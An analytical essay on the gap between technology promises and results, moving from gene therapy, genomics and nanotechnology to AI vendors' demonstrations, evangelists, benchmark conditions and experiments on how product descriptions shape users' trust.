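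European regulators licensed their first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, within the period the government had forecast. Hardly anybody benefited, because Glybera treated an extremely rare disease and cost about a million euros. Its maker gave it up in 2017 after a single commercial sale. More useful treatments followed for an inherited form of blindness, for a muscle-wasting disease that kills infants and, in 2023, for sickle-cell disease. It would therefore have been premature to declare failure in 2010, or to declare success just because the government had met its date.

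The Icelanders who believed the promise of genomics were not the people who eventually gained from it. The company deCODE Genetics wanted to find disease genes by combining Icelanders' family trees, health records and blood samples, and in 1998 parliament passed a law allowing a company to build a national database of health records. According to Brown, supporters justified the scheme by offering Icelanders privileged access to new drugs and a share of the profits. The government also pressed for citizens to be allowed to buy deCODE shares on an unregulated market before the company was listed. Many invested large sums of their own money, and by late 2002 the shares had lost more than 90% of their value.

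The database was never completed, and deCODE went bankrupt in 2009. By then, however, its scientists were among the most productive in human genetics, and the American drug company Amgen bought the business for $415 million in 2012. The enthusiasts had a good case scientifically, but Icelanders who bought shares during the excitement of 1999 and held on to them got nothing from the sale.

### The genome and the "biotech revolution"

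The promises for the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA, were much broader. Brown recalls that the biologist Walter Gilbert predicted in 1992 that people would one day pull a compact disc holding their DNA sequence from a pocket and say, "here is a human being". When President Bill Clinton announced a first draft of the genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the project, wrote in a 2001 article with Victor McKusick that he expected tests by 2010 that could predict a person's risk of up to a dozen common conditions, and drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure designed from genetic knowledge by 2020.

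In *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004), Nightingale and Martin compared spending on medical research and development with several measures of output, and found that output had not kept pace. They concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as most technologies do, and that policymakers were relying on wildly optimistic expectations. BioEdge quotes their description of a "substantial mismatch" between the real world and what policymakers, consultants and social scientists expected. A longer 2007 study with the same main title, which they wrote with Michael Hopkins and others, again found no evidence of a revolution in health care. By 2010 Collins had conceded that the genome project had not yet directly affected most people's medical care.

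Reading one person's genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Doctors routinely choose some cancer drugs by the mutations in a tumour, test for Down's syndrome from a pregnant woman's blood, and find the causes of rare childhood diseases that used to go undiagnosed. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for his own mutation. For common conditions like diabetes and high blood pressure, though, doctors still choose drugs for most patients without looking at their DNA. The disc Gilbert described is now easy to make, but it describes a human being much less completely than he suggested.

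This mixed result mostly supports Nightingale and Martin, who doubted the speed of the change and described slow progress over decades. Readers who took "myth" in their title to mean that little would ever come of genomics were wrong.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

Nanotechnology uses structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, a nanometre being a millionth of a millimetre. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe it as an umbrella term that joined existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry and attached "golden" promises to it. Like the membrane researchers in van Lente's study, many of these scientists were already doing the work when it was given a shared name and shared expectations of its future. Some found the name limiting as well as useful.

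The best-known promise appeared in a workshop report published by the US National Science Foundation in 2001 and edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge. It estimated that nanotechnology would account for about $1 trillion a year of products and services worldwide by 2015, including roughly $340 billion in materials and $300 billion in electronics. Roco was also a leading architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme that the forecast helped to justify. Officials, consultants and companies repeated the total for years, usually without the breakdown. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. It is hard to know how much the forecast contributed to this, but it was useful to anyone arguing that the country must not fall behind.

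Whether the forecast came true depends almost entirely on what counts as a nanotechnology product. If a manufacturer puts a $50 nanoparticle coating on a $30,000 car, one analyst might add $50 to the nanotechnology market and another $30,000. Lux Research counted whole products. In 2004 it raised the forecast to $2.6 trillion by 2014, and in 2014 it reported that the total had passed $1 trillion in 2013. BCC Research counted more narrowly and put the market at roughly $26 billion in 2014.

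Electronics shows the problem clearly. By the early 2000s chip makers were producing transistors smaller than 100 nanometres, as their industry's own plans had long required. The world spent about $335 billion on semiconductors in 2015. If all of those sales count as nanotechnology, the forecast for electronics was met, but most of them would have happened even if nobody had ever used the word. A promise can also be performative in this weaker sense, when people make it come true by relabelling what they already sell.

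The scientists also disagreed about which future the word "nanotechnology" referred to. The engineer Eric Drexler had made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), which imagined assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules one at a time. He also warned that self-copying machines might get out of control. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers couldn't work. He said that controlling all the atoms in a reaction would take more "fingers" than there was room for, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

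In an exchange printed by *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Drexler replied that his proposal had never involved such fingers. He argued that precise molecular construction must be possible because living cells already contain machinery that builds proteins by guiding molecules into position. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water, which rules out many of the materials an assembler was supposed to make, and accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler had a good reply to the argument about fingers, but showing that cells can build proteins doesn't show that a machine can build nearly anything. Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler or proved that one is impossible.

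Cynthia Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) helps explain why the dispute mattered outside chemistry. Selin argues that the field drew much of its appeal from remote and spectacular visions, and that its advocates then applied the term to more immediate work so that it could begin to deliver something. Officials seeking money for better coatings and catalysts could benefit from the excitement Drexler had created, but his runaway machines were a liability. Defining nanotechnology as anything below 100 nanometres kept the excitement without the machines and made the trillion dollars far easier to reach.

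### Where does the exaggeration come in?

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerating genetic research. In *Do the print media "hype" genetic research?* (2004), Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield compared 627 newspaper stories from Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia with the 111 scientific papers they reported. They found no exaggerated claims in 63 per cent of the stories, slight exaggeration in 26 per cent, and moderate or high exaggeration in 11 per cent. Omissions were more common than exaggeration, especially in the scientific papers. Only 15 per cent of the stories and 5 per cent of the papers discussed costs or risks.

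In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They checked each for the same kinds of overstatement. Of the press releases, 40 per cent gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, 33 per cent overstated cause and effect, and 36 per cent exaggerated what animal results meant for human health. When a press release exaggerated what an animal study meant for people, 86 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 10 per cent when it did not.

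This doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because some findings may tempt press officers and journalists equally to exaggerate. But the gap is large enough that copying seems the most likely explanation for much of it. The researchers also found little sign that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, which suggests that universities could stop exaggerating without losing much coverage.

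Both studies measure accuracy against the scientific paper, so they can't detect exaggeration in the paper itself or show whether the treatment eventually worked. A reporter may describe a mouse experiment accurately and still leave readers expecting a cure that never arrives. Bailey and Balls found excessive speculation in every article they examined, partly because they assessed claims of future benefit and knew how things had turned out.

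The people who write company announcements sometimes know what they are leaving out. Brown reproduces a notice from a January 2000 press release by the parent company of Celera Genomics, which was racing the public project to read the genome. American securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over failed predictions if they list the risks. Below the main story, the company therefore warned that Celera's business plan had no precedent and that the value of some of its genetic data was uncertain, both of which investors would have wanted to know.

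Some of the people with the most to hope for wanted breakthroughs to be publicized later. A man with Parkinson's disease in one of Brown and Michael's discussion groups did not object to researchers announcing a breakthrough in a medical journal, but he wanted them to keep it from the general public until patients were 12 to 18 months from being able to use it. This would be difficult because researchers usually need publicity most when a treatment is much further away.

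### What can AI companies' promises be tested against?

These cases are a biased sample, because people interested in disappointment tend to study disappointing technologies. The Expectations Network's *About the network* page, for example, introduces its group of researchers by observing that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. The cases are more useful for suggesting questions about AI than for estimating how likely its promises are to fail.

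Most of the promises came from people who understood the technology and needed money for it. White and Collins were eminent scientists, but the dates they predicted were still wrong. Brown and Michael suggest that a scientist can be cautious as a researcher and certain as an entrepreneur without feeling any contradiction. For AI, this is fairly easy to check by comparing what a company's engineers write about a model's failures in a technical report with what its evangelist says about the model on stage. Both had access to the same results, so if the evangelist leaves out most of the failures, the certainty comes from the change of role.

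It is less clear whether disappointment makes people more skeptical of the next promise. A kidney surgeon who had watched xenotransplantation fail told Brown and Michael that stem cells, the next great hope, would probably not face the same level of obstacles. A biotechnology researcher in Edinburgh expected them to hit the "same brick walls". Buyers disappointed by one AI product might similarly distrust the next, or decide that the problem was specific to the first.

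Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from a rise in share price long before anyone knows whether a treatment works, while investors, patients and governments bear the later losses. An AI vendor's claims about accuracy therefore deserve more trust if its contract refunds the customer for wrong answers than if it collects a year's fee in advance.

The forecasts for pig organs took about seven years to correct, counting from *The Times* story to Greenstein's admission, and those for the genome took about ten. The nanotechnology forecast was never clearly corrected because nobody had settled what to count. Many AI claims should be quicker to check. Borup and Konrad note that the gap between promise and product is usually smaller for consumer goods than for new fields of research. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a few seconds, whereas nobody could try a genomic medicine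 at home. Trying a chatbot can correct both overestimates and underestimates, since a sceptic may discover that it can do something they had thought impossible.

Trying a product is a much better test of capability than of reliability. If an AI system answers 20 refund e-mails correctly, a shop owner may reasonably be impressed, but a system that gets one e-mail in twenty wrong would still pass this test about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). The test would also be out of date if the company replaced the underlying model a few months later. The owner can't test a promise about what AI will do in ten years, and is in much the same position as someone reading promises about pig hearts in 1995.

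Another important difference is that Imutran couldn't offer patients a pig heart until regulators agreed to a trial. Poor results in monkeys therefore stopped the product before any patient received one of the company's hearts, though investors lost money and hundreds of primates died. A firm selling a chatbot for refund e-mails usually needs no such permission, so its customers may be the first to find out how often it fails.

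## How do AI companies show what their models can do?

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, offered $240,000 to $315,000 a year for someone to win over start-ups. *Applied AI Technical Evangelist, Startup Ecosystem* (2026) describes the job. The evangelist leads live sessions in which founders send their first request to Claude and, ideally, end up committed to it. Many sessions take place at venture capital firms and accelerators (programmes that train and fund young companies), because one friendly investor can bring in dozens of founders. The evangelist also runs build-a-thons, where people build something with the product in a day or two, and writes sample code that should let a two-person team release a product within a week. IBTimes UK's *What Is a 'Claude Evangelist'?* puts the base pay of senior AI engineers in the United States at $200,000 to $312,000,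 which is close to what Anthropic offered the evangelist.

Anthropic wants its evangelist to give real demonstrations of what Claude can do for common start-up needs, "not marketing-grade toy examples", and to handle hard questions from a room full of founders. But it measures success by "developer activation, net new logos, and ecosystem engagement". Activation means starting to use the product, and a new logo is a new customer company.

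The measures partly support the demand for honesty, because founders who can program will soon find out if a demonstration was a trick, and they talk to each other. But activation can happen in an afternoon, while unreliability may take weeks to notice. Suppose an evangelist shows 100 founders only the tasks that work. Forty start building, and ten are still customers six months later. A colleague shows another 100 founders the same tasks, but also how often the model fails and how to catch the failures. Only 25 start building, but 15 stay that long. The colleague has done more for the company but scores lower on activation. Anthropic mentions keeping customers, but as something the evangelist hands over to the sales side.

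A genuine demonstration can also mislead, because it shows what a model can do but not how often it fails. None of the measures in the advertisement depends on whether founders left with an accurate idea of how often Claude would fail. A conscientious evangelist would care about that anyway, and Anthropic may track it somewhere else. Still, the pressure to meet such measures is familiar in the trade. In *The Third Reset*, Ahmed looks back on a career in developer relations at IBM, Red Hat and several start-ups, and says the start-ups constantly demanded numbers and almost nobody there would wait eighteen months for results.

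### Evangelists for sellers and buyers

Other companies want their evangelists to write less code and tell more stories. Bloomberg Government's *Hands-on AI Corporate Evangelists Surface as Hot Commodity* (2026) quotes an Adobe advertisement for an AI evangelist who will work with product, marketing and sales staff on "compelling narratives that resonate with Americas customers". Salesforce has a chief digital evangelist, and Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, has two evangelists with different roles. An executive can check much less when listening to a narrative than a programmer can when watching someone write code.

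Companies that buy AI now have evangelists too, who look for tools that suit the business and try to get colleagues to accept them. Bloomberg Government describes them as promoting AI's potential rather than worrying about its dangers. In MacKenzie's scheme they would sit near the bottom of the certainty trough, where uncertainty is lowest, because they are committed to a technology that other people test. But the work may also make them less certain. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official who now runs an advisory firm, told Bloomberg Government that many are discovering how much of a company's work they have to redesign before AI is useful.

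At least some AI evangelists started out knowing little more than their audiences. Angie Jones, who runs developer relations at the payments company Block, told a conference of evangelists that her team had spent three years promoting another product when Block cancelled it and moved them to Goose, an AI agent. In Jones (2025), *DevRel's biggest stage yet*, she recalls that the team didn't know much about AI at the time and decided to say so. Block later gave all 12,000 of its employees access to Goose, and the chief executive asked her team to teach them, including the lawyers, marketing staff and executive assistants. Jones chose to learn in public, but an evangelist could also bluff. Rachel Dzombak, who teaches people in these roles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bloomberg Government that the barrier to calling oneself an AI expert is "functionally zero right now".

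What evangelists say about a model probably also depends on which department they report to. *The Rise of Developer Evangelism* (Hines, 2020) cites a survey by the consultancy Hoopy in which 35 per cent of developer relations teams belonged to marketing, nearly a quarter belonged to engineering, and 16 per cent were separate departments. A team inside engineering should have easier access to internal test results and find them harder to ignore. The survey predates ChatGPT, however, and nobody seems to have compared what marketing and engineering teams tell their audiences.

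### Live demonstrations and edited videos

A live demonstration proves that the product can do the task at least once without anyone choosing the best take, but it doesn't show how the presenter chose the task. A presenter who has tried fifty tasks and found three that nearly always work can demonstrate those three all year without cheating.

Ahmed remembers when an evangelist could write a little code on stage to send a text message to a phone, and repeat the same demonstration for two or three years. An AI agent may do something on stage that it never did in forty rehearsals. Presenters can reduce this risk by fixing the model version, or they can record the demonstration beforehand and talk over it. Recording is sensible, but it removes the main advantage of a live demonstration, especially if the presenter doesn't say that it was recorded.

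Ahmed and Jones both recommend leaving failures in demonstrations. Jones's team builds things on live streams because developers need to learn how to recover when the AI goes wrong, and they can't learn that from an edited video. She also says developers don't trust polished demonstrations and her team's posts about everyday tasks do better than the extravagant ones. She gives no figures, and both are advising fellow evangelists on how to do the job well, so most evangelists may do something else. If Jones is right about developers, though, evangelists have a stronger selfish reason to be honest with them than in videos for the general public.

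The mathematics of editing is simple. Suppose an agent completes a task 30 per cent of the time. It fails eight times in a row with a probability of 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6 per cent, so a company that films eight takes has a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is practically certain to give them one. A viewer who sees only the successful take therefore learns almost nothing about which agent it was. With a single live attempt, success would be three times as likely from the better agent, which is still not proof, but is at least worth something. (All this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent can't do the task at all, no number of takes will help, so the video is still decent evidence of capability.)

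Google's best-known AI video had a different problem, because it also changed the task. *Hands on with Gemini* appeared on 6 December 2023, with the first version of Google's Gemini model. In it, a presenter draws, does tricks and holds up objects while Gemini comments aloud, apparently in real time. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video had been viewed 1.6 million times when Google confirmed that its staff had shown Gemini still images and typed the questions. In one scene the presenter squeezes a rubber duck and Gemini seems to work out from the sound what it is made of, but Gemini hadn't heard the squeak and somebody had typed that the duck squeaked.

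Google had published most of this itself. On the day the video came out, Chen (2023) explained the prompts in *How it's Made*, on Google's site for developers. Given only a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when given all three hands together and a hint that this was a game. For a trick with a ball under three cups, Google's staff told Gemini where the ball started and worked through two swaps as examples, and Chen admits that Gemini still sometimes got it wrong. In the video, Gemini seems to invent a game of guessing countries on a map, but the prompt Chen published contains the rules and examples of a right and a wrong guess.

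Fortune (2023) reports that Google vice-president Sissie Hsiao defended the video a few days later as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened some parts. This is a fair defence against the charge that Google invented Gemini's answers, but it doesn't address the actual complaint that a model that answers typed questions about photographs is a different product from one that watches and listens. A developer who read Chen's post would have understood this within minutes, but most of the video's 1.6 million viewers presumably never saw the post.

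Google later demonstrated roughly what the video had implied. Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates* describes Project Astra, a 2024 prototype that took in speech and live video together, and Google Cloud's *Real-time Multimodal AI* advertises a competition in which Gemini comments on people's toy-block constructions as they build. Both came too late to help a company that had started work in December 2023 on a product that needed live video.

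### Devin, the "AI software engineer"

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, an agent that writes software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* notes that the demonstration came out just as Cognition announced $21 million from investors, so developers weren't the only audience. The launch combined a chart, several videos and a waiting list, which turned out to differ greatly in strength as evidence.

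Cognition's chart of benchmark results was the best of its demonstrations of Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) reported results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Devin solved 13.86 per cent, against 1.96 per cent for the best earlier system, or 4.80 per cent when earlier models were told which files to change. Cognition disclosed that it had tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark. With about 570 problems, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, far too small to explain the lead. Part of the lead came from the setup, since Devin could run and correct its code while the older models had to write a fix in one go, but customers would get that setup too. The main fact a hurried reader could miss was that Devin had failed on 86 per cent of the problems.

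The videos gave a different impression. Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, "and it could do those too!" ITPro quotes a stronger version, that Devin could "make money taking on messy Upwork tasks". In April, Carl Brown, a software developer who uses AI coding tools himself, went through the Upwork video frame by frame. The customer had wanted instructions for running existing software on a rented server, but Devin had written code instead. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had apparently created itself. Brown did the job in about half an hour, while the times visible in the video suggested that Devin had spent many hours on it. Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes him as saying, "All of this stuff makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work."

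Few people could check for themselves, because Cognition at first gave access only to selected users. Companies have decent reasons to limit access, including a shortage of computing power and, for some models, safety, but doing so distorts what everyone else hears. If 200 people get early access and the tool works well for 30 of them, those 30 have something exciting to post. The other 170 may keep quiet without being asked, because they suspect they did something wrong or don't want to lose their access.

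Three developers at the research company Answer.AI noticed that social media was full of enthusiasm for Devin but had few detailed accounts of anyone using it. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes the 20 real tasks they gave it. Devin completed three and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive. It spent more than a day trying to do something a hosting service didn't support, and made up features in the process. One developer spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then wrote it alone in 90 minutes.

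The testers' first two tasks with Devin both worked. If they had stopped there, they could have truthfully told their followers that it had a perfect record. When Devin began to fail, they wondered whether they were using it wrong, and many early users presumably say nothing at that point. The testers found no way to predict which tasks would succeed. For a buyer, that may be worse than the low success rate, because it means checking everything Devin does.

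Devin succeeded at three of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, or 15 per cent, almost exactly the figure on Cognition's chart. This is partly a coincidence, since the tasks were different and 20 is a small sample. But anybody who had taken the chart literally and ignored the videos would have expected about that result. The test is also weak evidence of what Devin can do now, because Cognition has since released Devin 2.2 and a feature that splits large jobs among several copies of the agent.

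### How the test conditions decide the score

Launch charts have become harder to read as companies have found more ways to get a good score out of the same model. They can let it think for longer, give it tools, run it many times and take the most common answer, or build a harness, which is software around the model that organises and checks its work. These methods are all legitimate, and customers can pay to use most of them. But if a chart doesn't list the methods used, readers can't tell what a customer would have to do to get the same result.

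ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on it, as verified by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Astra achieved that score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. The 100 per cent score is the better guide to what Astra can do when engineers fit the software around it to its strengths, as a large customer might. The 70.3 per cent score is the one to compare with other companies' models on the standard setup. If a chart showed only Astra's 100 per cent, a rival with 80 per cent on the standard setup would appear to be well behind, even though it had scored higher than Astra on the same setup.

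First Proof (2026) tested several AI systems on ten research mathematics problems, with 24 hours and no human help, and published the costs along with the scores. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra problems cost about $926 each, compared with about $5 for each of the first seven. Someone who needs a particular theorem may be willing to pay that much, but a teacher with a hundred exercises to check would not.

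Companies haven't always disclosed the conditions under which their models were tested. When OpenAI announced its o3 and o3-mini models, around the beginning of 2025, each had one score of 10 per cent or less on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and another of 25 per cent or more. Somebody involved in testing at Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, commented under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that o3-mini had scored 11 per cent in their own test. The commenter didn't know what had produced the higher scores and was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

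### Free credits and build-a-thons

Free use of the product is probably the most informative thing a company can give a buyer. Many AI companies offer start-ups credits, which pay for a set amount of use. With enough credits, the shop from earlier could run the model on 1,000 old refund e-mails and count the mistakes, which would test reliability much better than a demonstration. But the shop would have to check the results itself, and people who have just received free credits may prefer to start building with the model.

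Credits also make it easy to ignore the price. If each refund costs four cents in model use, 500 refunds a day cost about $600 a month. The shop doesn't pay this until the credits run out, and by then its staff may have built the whole refund process around one company's model. That gives the company a good reason to offer credits, even if it misleads no one.

The main advantage of a build-a-thon is that people try the product themselves, on their own ideas. The weakness is that an expert is there to help. If an agent gets stuck on a step, the evangelist suggests another way to phrase the instruction, and the team carries on. By the end of the day, the team has built something that works and learned how to build it, but they haven't seen how the product performs without an expert's help.

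Small differences in how reliably an agent completes each step can become large over a long job. An agent that completes each step correctly 98 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error 67 per cent of the time (0.98 to the twentieth power). At 95 per cent per step, it will finish only 36 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone could tell these two agents apart by watching single steps for an afternoon. A company could also make an excellent video with either, since even the less reliable agent has a 97 per cent chance of at least one perfect run in eight takes. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, which makes them more reliable than this calculation suggests, but they can also carry an unnoticed mistake into every later step.

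Jones told her audience that the field was already full of demo apps, and that developers would soon need help turning them into software that a team could rely on. In its advertisement, Anthropic also describes getting founders to a working product. But it asks for sessions that take developers from curious to building "within a single event", and most of the work of making software reliable comes after the event.

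### Paid influencers and customers

Companies also pay people with large followings to show their products. Viewers see someone who isn't an employee use the product, often for a more ordinary task than a launch video would show. In the United States the influencer has to disclose the payment, whereas the arrangements that Microsoft's evangelists recommended in the 1990s were not public. Even with disclosure, viewers can't tell how many attempts the influencer threw away, or whether a bad result would have led to a bad review or to no video.

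A happy customer is more convincing because they paid for the product and weren't paid to praise it, but it still helps to read the customer's own account. At a 2026 conference run by AI Engineer, a speaker named Bailey presented Google's Gemini models and said that Augment Code, a maker of programming tools, had switched its default model to Gemini. In its published account, Augment describes adding Gemini alongside models from other companies. Augment updated that account at some point, and Bailey may have known something that wasn't in it, so this could be an honest misunderstanding. But a developer in the audience who heard that Augment had switched would probably conclude that Gemini was better, not just worth adding.

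### The Erdős posts

Employees' social media posts are often the fastest and most detailed source on what a new model can do, because the employees have used it for weeks. But the posts don't go through the checks that a press release or a paper would, and colleagues repeat them.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists which are still open. In October 2025 people at OpenAI were using GPT-5, then its leading model, to search for solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made a larger claim, that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously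 unsolved Erdős problems".

GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his website only meant that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Bloom thought the literature search was impressive and saw no need to describe it as something else.

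Sellke, who was closer to the mathematics, kept the qualification, and the executive who passed the news on dropped it. This fits MacKenzie's trough, though haste could explain a single exchange just as well. The word "found" made the mistake easier, since it can mean either "looked up" or "worked out". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that much AI vocabulary is ambiguous in this way. When researchers say that a model shows "reasoning", for example, they may mean only that it writes out intermediate text before its answer, while other people take the word to mean something much closer to human thought. If somebody objects, the researchers can fall back on the narrow meaning. LaCroix and colleagues would count this as strategic even when nobody intends to deceive, because the effect is foreseeable. Weil couldn't fall back on "looked up", because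 "previously unsolved" ruled it out, and that may be why the correction came so quickly.

AI models solved such problems within a year of this episode. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians improved on its result within weeks. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three other Erdős problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse*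 (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

These proofs are far better evidence than Weil's post because any mathematician can check them, but they don't show how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce their successes and not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. For this benchmark, Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI, chose 68 of the more interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026. Each of five AI models had $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

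Two solutions for at most $20,400 would have been astonishing in October 2025, and might still be a bargain for a mathematics department. But a mathematician who has read only the announcements and spends $300 on a favourite problem from the list will probably not get a solution.

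## What do buyers come to believe about reliability?

Researchers have run several experiments on how an AI system's description changes what people think of it. They mostly asked people whether the system was useful, intelligent or trustworthy, and rarely asked how often it would be right, which is what the shop owner with 500 refund e-mails a day needs to know. The results are better evidence of people's general impressions of a system than of how reliable they think it is, though a buyer with a very good impression will probably check its work less.

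### One system, several descriptions

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most closely imitates a vendor's product page. In it, 162 people in the United States each used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page for the model they were about to use, a third saw one for a better model, and the rest saw one for a worse model. For example, someone might read about GPT-5 and then use GPT-3.5.

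Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for people who had read an understated one. This gap of 0.66 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 68 per cent of the time. For usefulness and ease of use, the gap was 0.43 standard deviations. After three tasks, both groups' views had become more accurate and the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

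People given the inflated description thought less of the model after using it, while people given the understated description thought more of it. Morabito and colleagues also argue that users rate a model by whether it meets their expectations, and hardly at all by the quality of what they produce with it. I would put less weight on this claim, partly because people who say that a model exceeded their expectations will naturally also say that their opinion of it has improved. The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human graders, who agreed with each other no better. With scores this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real link between quality and opinion.

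On the acronym task, people given the inflated description also submitted answers about twice as close to the model's own wording as those from people given the understated one. Part of this difference may come from the models themselves, since only a weaker model can be oversold. But if the same happens in a shop, an owner who has heard great things about a model will send out more of its drafts unedited.

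However, a good description can't do much for a bad product. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 participants that a mental health support chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. About half then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s. Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that 88 per cent of those given the caring description believed it, but only 44 per cent of those given the manipulative one did.

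In the paper's supplementary tables, average trust in the GPT-3 chatbot was 5.13 out of 7 among people who had heard that it was caring, 4.59 among those who had heard that it had no motives, and 3.81 among those who had heard that it was manipulative. The highest and lowest averages differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings of its mental health advice also differed, although all three groups used the same chatbot. Trust in ELIZA was about 2 out of 7 whatever people had heard.

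People may even give credit to an AI system that doesn't exist. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words and told them an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, when nothing was. Among the 255 people analysed in the first experiment, telling them the system responded to their mistakes raised expectations slightly, but telling them it read their stress through a webcam had no clear effect.

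In the second experiment, 75 people tried 40 puzzles with the imaginary stress-reading AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without. They solved about 61 per cent, or about 24 puzzles, both times, and afterwards they still believed they had done better with the AI. The effect size for their self-ratings was 0.64 before the puzzles and 0.45 after, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum.

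Sixty-one per cent of 40 is a little over 24, so people's forecasts with the imaginary AI were almost exactly right. Without the AI, they expected to do worse than they did. A false claim can therefore make someone's forecast more accurate, and a rise in expectations isn't enough to show that people have become overoptimistic.

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students a clicking task with an ordinary office mouse and claimed that AI was steadying the cursor, in one version with the help of a fake sensor for heart rate and sweat. A supervisor read the technical description aloud in person, and the team staged a minor connection error to make it more believable, which is about as close as any of these experiments came to an evangelist's demonstration. The students expected to do better with the supposed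 AI, but their speed, accuracy, workload and ratings of the mouse didn't measurably change. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

### Do viewers see through a demonstration video?

In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) showed 12 short robot videos to each of 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Some videos showed robots acting on their own, some showed robots under a person's remote control, and some were computer-generated. The real footage came from the institute where Nakajima worked, so Nakajima could check viewers' answers against what the robots could do.

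Viewers who received no explanation did little better than chance at recognising remote control, with 52 per cent of answers correct. They mistook most of the computer-generated videos for real footage. In about 44 per cent of cases, they overestimated the range of conditions in which the robot could do its task, for example by assuming it would work in the real world when it worked only in a laboratory. In 35 per cent of cases they overestimated the range of tasks it could do, and in 28 per cent they judged that range correctly. In most of the remaining 37 per cent they presumably underestimated it, so the videos didn't make everybody too optimistic.

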